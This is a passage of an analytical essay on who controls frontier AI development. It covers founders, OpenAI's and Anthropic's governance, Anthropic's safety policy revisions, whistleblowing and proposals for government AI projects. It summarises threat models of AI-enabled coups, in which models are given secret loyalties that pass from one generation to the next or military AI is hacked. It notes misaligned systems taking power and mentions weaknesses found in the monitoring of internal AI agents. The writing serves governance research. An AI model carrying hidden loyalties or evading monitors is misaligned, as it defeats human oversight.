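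The testimony is better evidence of theories of control than the verdict is. Altman testified that the founders did not think AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). He also testified that Musk had claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman said that Musk disliked trusting others with important decisions and had a rule of joining only ventures he controlled (Quartz, 2026). Altman had an obvious interest in portraying Musk this way, though the 2017 letter supports his main point.

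Other witnesses described Altman in similar terms. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a former director, spoke of his "resistance of board oversight". The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Yet in 2017, after working closely with Altman for nearly two years, Sutskever and Brockman had praised him as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. Sutskever later changed his mind, and an outsider deciding which laboratory to join has much less to go on. This is a serious weakness in any plan that depends on picking the right leader.

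### More laboratories, and who holds the votes

Another drawback of relying on the right leader is that people who lose faith in one laboratory's leaders tend to found another. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder may have been right about the leaders they left or opposed. But every new frontier company adds a competitor to the race that worried Bostrom and another group that might wrongly release something dangerous.

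Some of these companies write founder control into their rules. SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. Before SpaceX's share sale that year, Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) explains that public shares carry one vote each, Musk's Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board however everyone else votes. New Space Economy's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) notes that, according to the company, no one but Musk can fire him. This is far more control than he asked for at OpenAI in 2017, at least in his written terms for a full board.

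Mark Zuckerberg also has a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Safe Superintelligence is private and doesn't have to publish who holds its votes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone could overrule Sutskever. Its founders promised to build nothing but a safe superintelligence and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. Someone who joins a laboratory because of its leaders also relies on them staying, and one of Safe Superintelligence's founders, its first chief executive Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

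However, SpaceX and Meta are poor tests of the founder control theory. Both companies' rules give the founder control, so someone who believes that formal rules determine who controls a company would make the same prediction. Better tests come from companies whose rules give someone else final authority, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

### Could AI free a leader from needing other people?

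A founder who holds all the votes still depends on engineers, as a dictator does on soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence and let one person or a very small group seize a state. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

The argument starts from people's ability to refuse. Soldiers decline to fire, officials resign and employees talk to the press, so anyone who wants to seize power must first win over many others. AI that can do their jobs removes this check, and one company could run many copies of it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company in 2030 might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently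 as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies.

They then describe three ways in which this workforce could end up serving a few people:

- Leaders could make AI systems openly loyal to themselves. A head of state might insist, during a crisis, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody might specify what happens when an order is illegal.
- The head of an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty. Once one generation is secretly loyal, it can build the same loyalty into the next, until the company's products are running in the armed forces.
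- A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. A chief executive might demand an unrestricted version on grounds of productivity while the company withholds it from staff and public.

These routes reinforce one another. A chief executive with AI systems that do research and answer only to him can have them insert secret loyalties without any other human knowing. The paper then describes several paths to a coup, including commanding military AI, hacking it, or using superior strategic advice to erode a democracy by more familiar means. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

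A person who does this may not have obviously bad motives. In one of the paper's scenarios, the head of a government AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse them. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman similarly worried that Musk might sincerely intend to give up control and later find a reason to keep it.

The proposed safeguards mostly aim to divide control. Developers should write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how models behave, have outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and build security that holds even against senior executives. They should also disclose what their models can do and share the capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should require all this by law or contract, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough military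 systems to stage a coup. Under these safeguards, a company's leaders should not be the only people who know what its best model can do, but the company need not publish the model's weights for everyone.

Davidson and colleagues accept that there is a real risk that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards. But they argue that one person can't remove all of them, government oversight for example, and that a leader may never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that rules can bind founders at least for a while, so someone who believes founders have complete control should find it unconvincing.

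Another objection is that no company may get far enough ahead. Davidson and colleagues list reasons why the number of frontier developers could grow, including theft and cheap imitation. Epoch AI measured a gap of about four months between open-weight and closed models, which seems to support those reasons. But Davidson puts a 40% chance on AI making three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after it fully automates AI research. If that happened, a rival four months behind would not be a counterweight.

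The paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and all three routes depend on AI well beyond what existed when the paper was published in April 2025. A commenter on LessWrong's *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other humans to control it, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power themselves. If so, preventing human coups also removes one route to an AI takeover.

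### What founders decided alone, and who stopped them

OpenAI's founders met little resistance when they decided what to publish. They agreed to the principle of becoming less open in a short email exchange, and nobody outside the group had to approve. At first, they had similar freedom over funding. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He eventually provided $38 million, according to Michigan Public, and stopped when he chose to.

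Yet Musk failed to get control of OpenAI, although he was its largest donor and Brockman and Sutskever were eager to work with him. He needed their consent because OpenAI had little besides them and their researchers. This is evidence against the idea that a single founder decides, but weaker evidence against the idea that a few leaders do, since the people who refused him were also founders.

Staff also had some influence. When the founders considered raising money by selling a digital currency in January 2018, members of the safety team objected, and Altman told Musk that getting the staff's agreement was important. The founders dropped the plan, though Musk had a different objection, that it would damage OpenAI's credibility. In 2023 Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return because, he testified, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. In that case the staff's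 power to leave protected a chief executive against the board. Davidson and colleagues expect this power to disappear first, once AI can do the researchers' work.

Suppliers constrain founders because nobody can train a frontier model without enormous computing power. When Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016 in return for promoting its products, Musk wanted a donation instead, with no contract and with either side free to end it at any time. Altman said the team wanted a more certain supply. Supplier and customer can also depend on each other. According to Axios, Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, so a company founded by former OpenAI leaders relies on one that Musk controls. But three months of those payments come to $3.75 billion, about 80% of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so Musk would lose a great deal of money by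 cutting off this rival.

Courts usually act late. Musk's suit could have removed Altman and Brockman from their posts, but it failed because he had waited too long. Musk has also lost before a jury to investors in the former Twitter, who accused him of trying to manipulate its share price before he bought it. *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge mostly upheld that verdict and that Musk is appealing. SpaceX's shareholders will find it harder to bring such a case. According to New Space Economy's account of the prospectus, they must use arbitration instead of jury trials and class actions, and they face restrictions on suing directors and officers.

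## The belief that company rules and boards decide

Lawsuits against founders come late, if at all, so restraining a company's leaders before they act requires rules that are already in place. People who believe in corporate governance think such rules can work. If they are right, a researcher who hasn't found a trustworthy founder can still ask for a charter that puts safety ahead of profit, directors who can dismiss the chief executive, tests that a model must pass before release, published risk assessments, and protection for employees who object.

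These measures suit supervised secrecy, in which the company keeps a dangerous model to itself but other people check how the company uses it. In the simple model, the measures lower a_f, the chance of abuse, without changing who runs the company. How far they lower it depends on whether the rules hold under pressure, so the researcher needs to know who can change each rule and what they would lose by changing it.

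### OpenAI's Charter and its board

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also said it expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons, as its founders had agreed by email in 2016.

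No outsider can enforce OpenAI's promise to help a rival. Its own leaders judge whether the rival shares their values and how close it is to success, and they can rewrite the Charter. Someone who believes in corporate governance might answer that the board was supposed to enforce the promise. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the non-profit's directors kept control of it, and investors such as Microsoft could not vote on who those directors were.

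In November 2023 four of the six directors used this power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need or seek the consent of Microsoft or the staff. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman came back, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

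The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. It concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The rule had worked in a narrow sense, since no court or shareholder overturned the dismissal. The directors lost because they could dismiss the chief executive but did not control the researchers and computing power that made his job important.

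This is strong evidence that formal authority is not enough. It is weaker evidence that founders always win, because Altman needed the support of the staff and Microsoft, and the directors gave both groups almost no explanation. A board that had prepared its evidence, lined up a successor and talked to senior researchers might have succeeded. The directors were also trying to remove a person rather than stop a model's release, and employees might fight harder to keep a popular chief executive than to keep a release date.

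OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions for the change. The directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release.

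OpenAI can't drop these conditions on its own, which makes them stronger than the Charter, but it can ask the attorneys general to change them. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI did so because its structure was making it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Someone who believes in corporate governance now has to predict how two elected or appointed officials would respond.

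### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic gives the power to choose most of its directors to people outside the company. Its outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and the lawyers drafted a trust whose power to elect directors would grow until it covered a majority of the board. According to Anthropic, the Trust's five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove these directors. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board.

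Anthropic then sold shares to the public, completing the offering in November 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out who votes on what:

| Class of stock | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
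| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. Formally, the trustees can outvote the founders on the board by choosing the right directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. Fortune had reported in June, before the sale, that a supermajority of investors could abolish the Trust.

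There is a case for such an override, since five unelected trustees with no money at stake could make a serious mistake. But a popular leader allied with the staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and the override would give the same kind of alliance at Anthropic a legal way to win. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees skilled at running companies might never confront the company over catastrophic risk, even if they had the power to win.

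### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

A board meets a few times a year, but a frontier company makes decisions about models every day. Safety policies are meant to settle some of those decisions in advance. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

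Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. It promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did. It turned most of the stricter safeguards, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) called "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some that it used only internally.

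Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a slower laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security the old policy implied was more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

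Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Someone who believes in founder control would have predicted that the leaders would keep the rule only until it threatened to hurt the business.

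Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to a more favourable view. They point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework has contained a similar exception since April 2025. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noticed that the old rule rewarded the company for not admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Even so, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have brought much more scrutiny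 than publishing an unfavourable report.

Their argument supports a modest version of the belief in corporate governance. A company has no reason to rewrite a rule that never constrains it, and Anthropic says the policy led it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy seems to have worked while compliance was manageable, but the company seems to have changed it when complying might have meant losing its position. In the simple model, such a rule lowers a_f for ordinary decisions but has little effect on it for the decisions with the most at stake.

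Anthropic has strengthened the policy as well as weakened it. Version 3.2, two months later, allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). This partly answers Williams and Freund's earlier complaint that the company would be "grading its own homework". But Anthropic made the change by revising its own policy, and could reverse it in the same way.

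### Mythos Preview, withheld by judgment

Six weeks after the revision, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in the categories that the policy covers, such as biological weapons and misaligned models, but it was worried about hacking. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and the new one did not mention them.

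Anthropic therefore chose secrecy by its own judgment, since its rules left the choice open. Someone who believes in founder control can point out that different leaders could have sold the model. A believer in corporate governance can answer that the company found the danger because it routinely tested models and published the results. Before allowing wide internal use of an early version on 24 February, the company had also held a 24-hour review, its first, of whether the model might damage its own systems. Both accounts fit the facts, so the case doesn't show which theory is right.

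Anthropic may also have missed a deadline that did apply. The new policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It published one for Mythos on 7 April, when it announced the model, but some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, argues that giving the model to companies whose software runs much of the internet was already a public deployment. The policy also set a 30-day deadline for certain internal models, but the 30 days began only when Anthropic "determined" that a model qualified, and the policy didn't say when Anthropic had to decide that.

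The writer thought a breach was probable in the first case and unclear in the second, and that neither case mattered much except as a sign of whether the company could follow a checklist. For a theory of control, it matters more that nobody has the authority to settle the argument, since Anthropic both wrote the terms and interprets them.

Anthropic also decided when the secrecy would end. It had promised to wait for better safeguards, and in June it released a new model of the same class in two forms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in recent tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows. Anthropic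 kept its promise in the sense that it added the safeguards before the release, but it also judged whether they were good enough. It did so about nine weeks after the first announcement, with competitors close behind.

### What 25 researchers expected companies to do

Researchers had already been predicting that companies would use their best models internally and withhold them from the public. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about models that can do a meaningful part of AI research. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven participants through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier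 companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

Field alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts. To produce the counts in the paper's charts, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's model, one transcript at a time and had it sort each participant's position. No second person coded the interviews independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would have agreed. The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts, which are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think because the sample was small and many participants were recruited through personal networks.

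The paper's abstract and its results also differ on three points:

| Subject | Abstract | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping models internal | 17 of 25 expected it increasingly | Of 20 with a clear answer, 10 expected it, 6 gave mixed answers and 4 expected public release |
| Concentration of power | One of the most frequent concerns | Raised in 6 interviews |
| Transparency | Almost all favoured it | 5 clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds |

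Field and colleagues do not explain the first difference. The abstract may use a looser definition. It refers to models "increasingly" reserved for companies or governments, which could cover the view that a company would sell a weaker version and keep the best one. But adding all six mixed answers to the ten still gives only 16. The lower figure is safer because the paper shows how the team arrived at it. By that count, half of those with a clear view, or 40% of everyone interviewed, expected companies to keep such models to themselves.

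The results on power contradict the abstract more directly. In 18 interviews, people worried that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they worried that institutions would fail to keep up, compared with six in which they worried about concentration of power. One former employee of a frontier company feared that the first developer to automate research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. The difference over transparency may not be real, since a person can favour disclosure without preferring it to a ban.

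Participants explained their forecasts mostly by money and competition. Twelve said that releasing a model would help rivals, and ten said that a company would rather spend scarce computing power on its own research. Only six mentioned security or the danger of the capability spreading. Ten gave the need to satisfy investors and earn revenue as a reason to expect release, and seven gave government intervention. One employee of a frontier company predicted that "the FBI would raid" a company that kept such a model to itself.

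Participants on either side did not commonly cite boards or charters as reasons, although some thought policies and culture would make companies behave differently. The interviewers did not ask who would decide, but people who thought a board or safety policy controlled these decisions had an obvious chance to say so.

The interviewers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Participants disagreed about whether these were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. Vague limits are hard to enforce, but a precise limit, such as a score on a test, may not match the danger it is meant to represent. Timing is also difficult, because a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. One former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but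 the most trustworthy", because a crude rule leaves less room for excuses.

By February 2026, Anthropic had met the same problems with its own thresholds and had moved away from fixed limits towards reporting, which the sceptics in the interviews preferred. But the participants suggested stronger measures than voluntary reports, including mandatory reporting on how far a company had automated its research and more outside visibility into the models it used internally.

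### Staff as a check on their own company

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company has left something out of its reports. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. The following month 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which six of them signed anonymously.

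In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to make four promises: not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help much because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

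The signatories had mixed beliefs about who controls the technology. Seven months after OpenAI's corporate structure had failed its best-known test, they wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that specially designed corporate structures are not enough to change this. Yet they addressed their requests to the companies. They seem to have believed that rules could bind a company if outsiders could find out when it broke them. If so, they saw disclosure as a way to make other rules work, not as a substitute for them.

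Anthropic has adopted some of this. It has a channel for reporting violations of its safety policy and a rule against retaliation, and in early 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. But a reporting channel is of limited use if reports go only to the people whose decision the employee is questioning. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues for more than a right to complain. It compares the protection objectors need to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment. Under its scheme, an outside supervisor would see who objected to a decision and what they said, while the public would learn who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it.

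### Can disclosure and law supply the force?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that voluntary rules are too weak. He rates six systems for governing AI on six criteria from political theory. The voluntary commitments of frontier companies do worst, failing on four: legitimacy, accountability, resilience, and whether the people affected can contest decisions. Accountability, in his definition, requires that outsiders can get information, demand a justification and impose consequences. He finds that frontier companies choose what to disclose, answer to no outside forum and face no penalty. The US Food and Drug Administration, which he rates as strong on accountability, can recall a medical device that uses AI or withdraw its authorisation.

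Rost stresses that these ratings are one person's judgments, and he can't tell whether the commitments fail because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. The second explanation gives people who believe in corporate governance more hope, since their theory includes the laws that bind companies. They can accept nearly everything Rost says about promises and conclude that legislators should make the promises legally binding.

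Some legislators have begun to do this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The law also forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The "right to warn" signatories had pointed out that this protection was missing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must also assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state every quarter. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies are expected to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models.

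Neither text specifies what a company must reveal about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose what the models can do, how long they work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access. Companies could give the public a summary and show sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. Charnock and colleagues also expect disclosure to change behaviour, because people take more care when they anticipate an audit. As an example of what outsiders can find, they cite a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

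SB 53 has limited power over companies. A $1 million fine is small for a company that raised more than $100 billion from selling shares. A company can also choose which of its promises become legally binding. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily break the law. Rost adds that SB 53 concerns reporting and gives nobody the authority to stop a deployment.

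Rosenbacke and colleagues treat disclosure as the first of three steps. A company could start now, without waiting for its rivals, by publishing who can stop a model, how long they have had that power, whether anyone has ever used or tested it, and how many decisions changed after someone objected. A contract could then give an outside body the authority to halt a release, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Those evaluators will be able to see far more than Rost's outsiders can, but the promise does not give them the power to stop anything. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making any further slowing of development depend on the rest of the industry slowing too.

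## The belief that governments will take charge

An outside body would probably need government backing to halt a release. Some AI researchers expect governments to go further and take control of the technology themselves. People who expect this can still recommend opposite measures, because they disagree about what a government would do with that power.

In the simple model, two researchers who differ only in how much they trust the government can disagree about whether secrecy is safer than openness. Suppose a company keeps a model secret, and s is the chance that a government later takes control of it. The expected harm of secrecy is then k + qN + (1 − q) · [(1 − s) · a_f + s · a_g] · c. Suppose also that a researcher trusts the company (a_f = 0.1) and puts q at 0.2. If she trusts the state even more (a_g = 0.05), the expected harm of secrecy falls from 38 units when a takeover is impossible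 to 30 when it is certain. If she fears the state (a_g = 0.5), it rises from 38 to 102, and openness, with an expected harm of 60, becomes the better choice once s passes about 34%.

Someone who trusts the state should want it involved early, with tight security around the models. Someone who fears the state can publish everything, but she can also try to lower a_g by writing limits into government contracts, lower s by refusing to work with the state, or divide control so that no single body has all of it.

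### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The best-known argument for early government involvement is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and called this claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expected officials to do little for years and then act suddenly, as they had with Covid in March 2020.

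He didn't expect the army to employ AI researchers directly, though he thought it might. He thought the government's relationship with AI companies would probably look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for computing power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies would develop civilian uses later, as Boeing did with jet airliners after building bombers.

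Aschenbrenner also argued that such a project would be better than the alternatives:

- A company can't protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service without the state's help.
- No chief executive or non-profit board should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance of AI companies "collapsed the first time" anyone tested it.
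- Competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, while a single project with a clear lead could spend some of that lead on it.
- Only a government could negotiate and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

The second argument combines two theories of control. Aschenbrenner believed founders would control the technology if nobody intervened, so he wanted the state to take over. He admitted he wasn't confident a government project would be competent, but if one was coming anyway, he wanted it to start early enough to secure the laboratories.

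*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) puts the security problem more strongly, asserting that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. It also notes that a congressional commission on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Security is a good reason for partnership with the government, even for people who don't think officials are wiser than executives. The state can vet staff and guard buildings in ways a company can't, and US law generally forbids employers from excluding non-citizens unless the government requires it.

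*Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that making this prediction affects what happens, because telling officials that AI is a decisive weapon in a contest with China encourages them to treat it as one and makes the dangerous race more likely. The objection doesn't show that the prediction is false, and it may even help explain why it could come true. But it weakens the step from "this will happen" to "we should help it happen soon", because the people who take that step help cause the outcome.

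### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wanted state involvement without a single national project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; released more widely in 2025), he proposed that the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies form a partnership to build shared computing clusters and train frontier models on them. His main precedent was the F-35 fighter, for which Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and allied countries shared the costs in return for access and work. He acknowledged that the F-35 had become notorious for delays and overspending.

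Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety before deployment | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding conflict | Allied | Private | National |
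| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These ranks are Belfield's judgments and don't measure how large the differences are, so adding them up wouldn't identify the best option. He ranked the national project as the most secure because a state can impose strict rules on staff and buildings, but also as the easiest to misuse because it concentrates so much power. An allied project would have to tell several governments what it was doing, which would make it harder to plan a surprise attack or turn the technology against a country's own citizens.

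The partnership would grow in stages. Members would agree on a pilot, buy the next generation of chips in advance, train one model, and expand only if that went well. Later they might absorb the remaining private projects and reassure rivals such as China by sharing some test results with them.

The weak point is who would make the final decisions. Belfield expected the US government to do so, because votes among members could produce deadlock or leave it outvoted. Allies could object and, as a last resort, leave. But Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that the threat to leave loses its force once a project is close to AGI, and the same could happen to allies' threats. Allies would still have more leverage than an employee, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the chips.

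Belfield's plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. He wrote that better algorithms, or ways to train models across scattered computers, would make all his proposals much less attractive.

### Nationalisation and the case against one project

Neither author expected the US government simply to buy or confiscate the frontier companies. Belfield thought this very unlikely because paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars, confiscation would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and the government had little recent experience of running large industries. It would also need the cooperation of researchers, many of whom hold shares in their employers. Since he wrote, the government has become somewhat more willing to own companies. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, though holding that stake is still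 far from running the company.

A government might not need to own anything to take charge of AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how it could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. The Act also gives the president some power over the distribution of scarce materials and services. A government that reserved most advanced chips for its own project might effectively ban frontier training anywhere else. Belfield read the Act more narrowly, as a way to give government orders priority. Estimates of s depend heavily on which reading courts would accept.

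Supporters of public control can argue that it would end the commercial race, place the most dangerous systems under elected officials, and let the public share the profits. One of the main arguments against a single project is that those officials could abuse their control of it. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its tentative guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. If one project has the only advanced systems, no rival has comparable AI to detect or resist a coup. Davidson and colleagues describe this danger in a scenario where the head of a government project gives its systems a secret loyalty.

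Belfield added that secrecy can make a state worse informed. In the Cold War, American officials feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, partly because few people could examine the evidence. As remedies, he suggested strong whistleblower protections and robust oversight by Congress and the courts.

Other critics doubt the prediction itself. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that private companies developed electricity and still supply most of it, even though every tank and missile depends on it. The same is true of steel, computing and explosives, for which the government is an important customer but often not the largest. This comparison is persuasive if AI turns out to be a general input to industry, but less so if a lead of a few months could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner assumed. Forethought recommends improving how either a single central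 project or several projects would turn out, rather than making a central one more likely. That seems sensible while it's unclear which kind of technology AI will be.

### Google and Project Maven

Researchers who feared the state had tried refusing to help it before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen people resigned.

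Google announced in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The staff had asked their own leaders for a decision and got it, which suggests the staff were right about who controlled Google's work.

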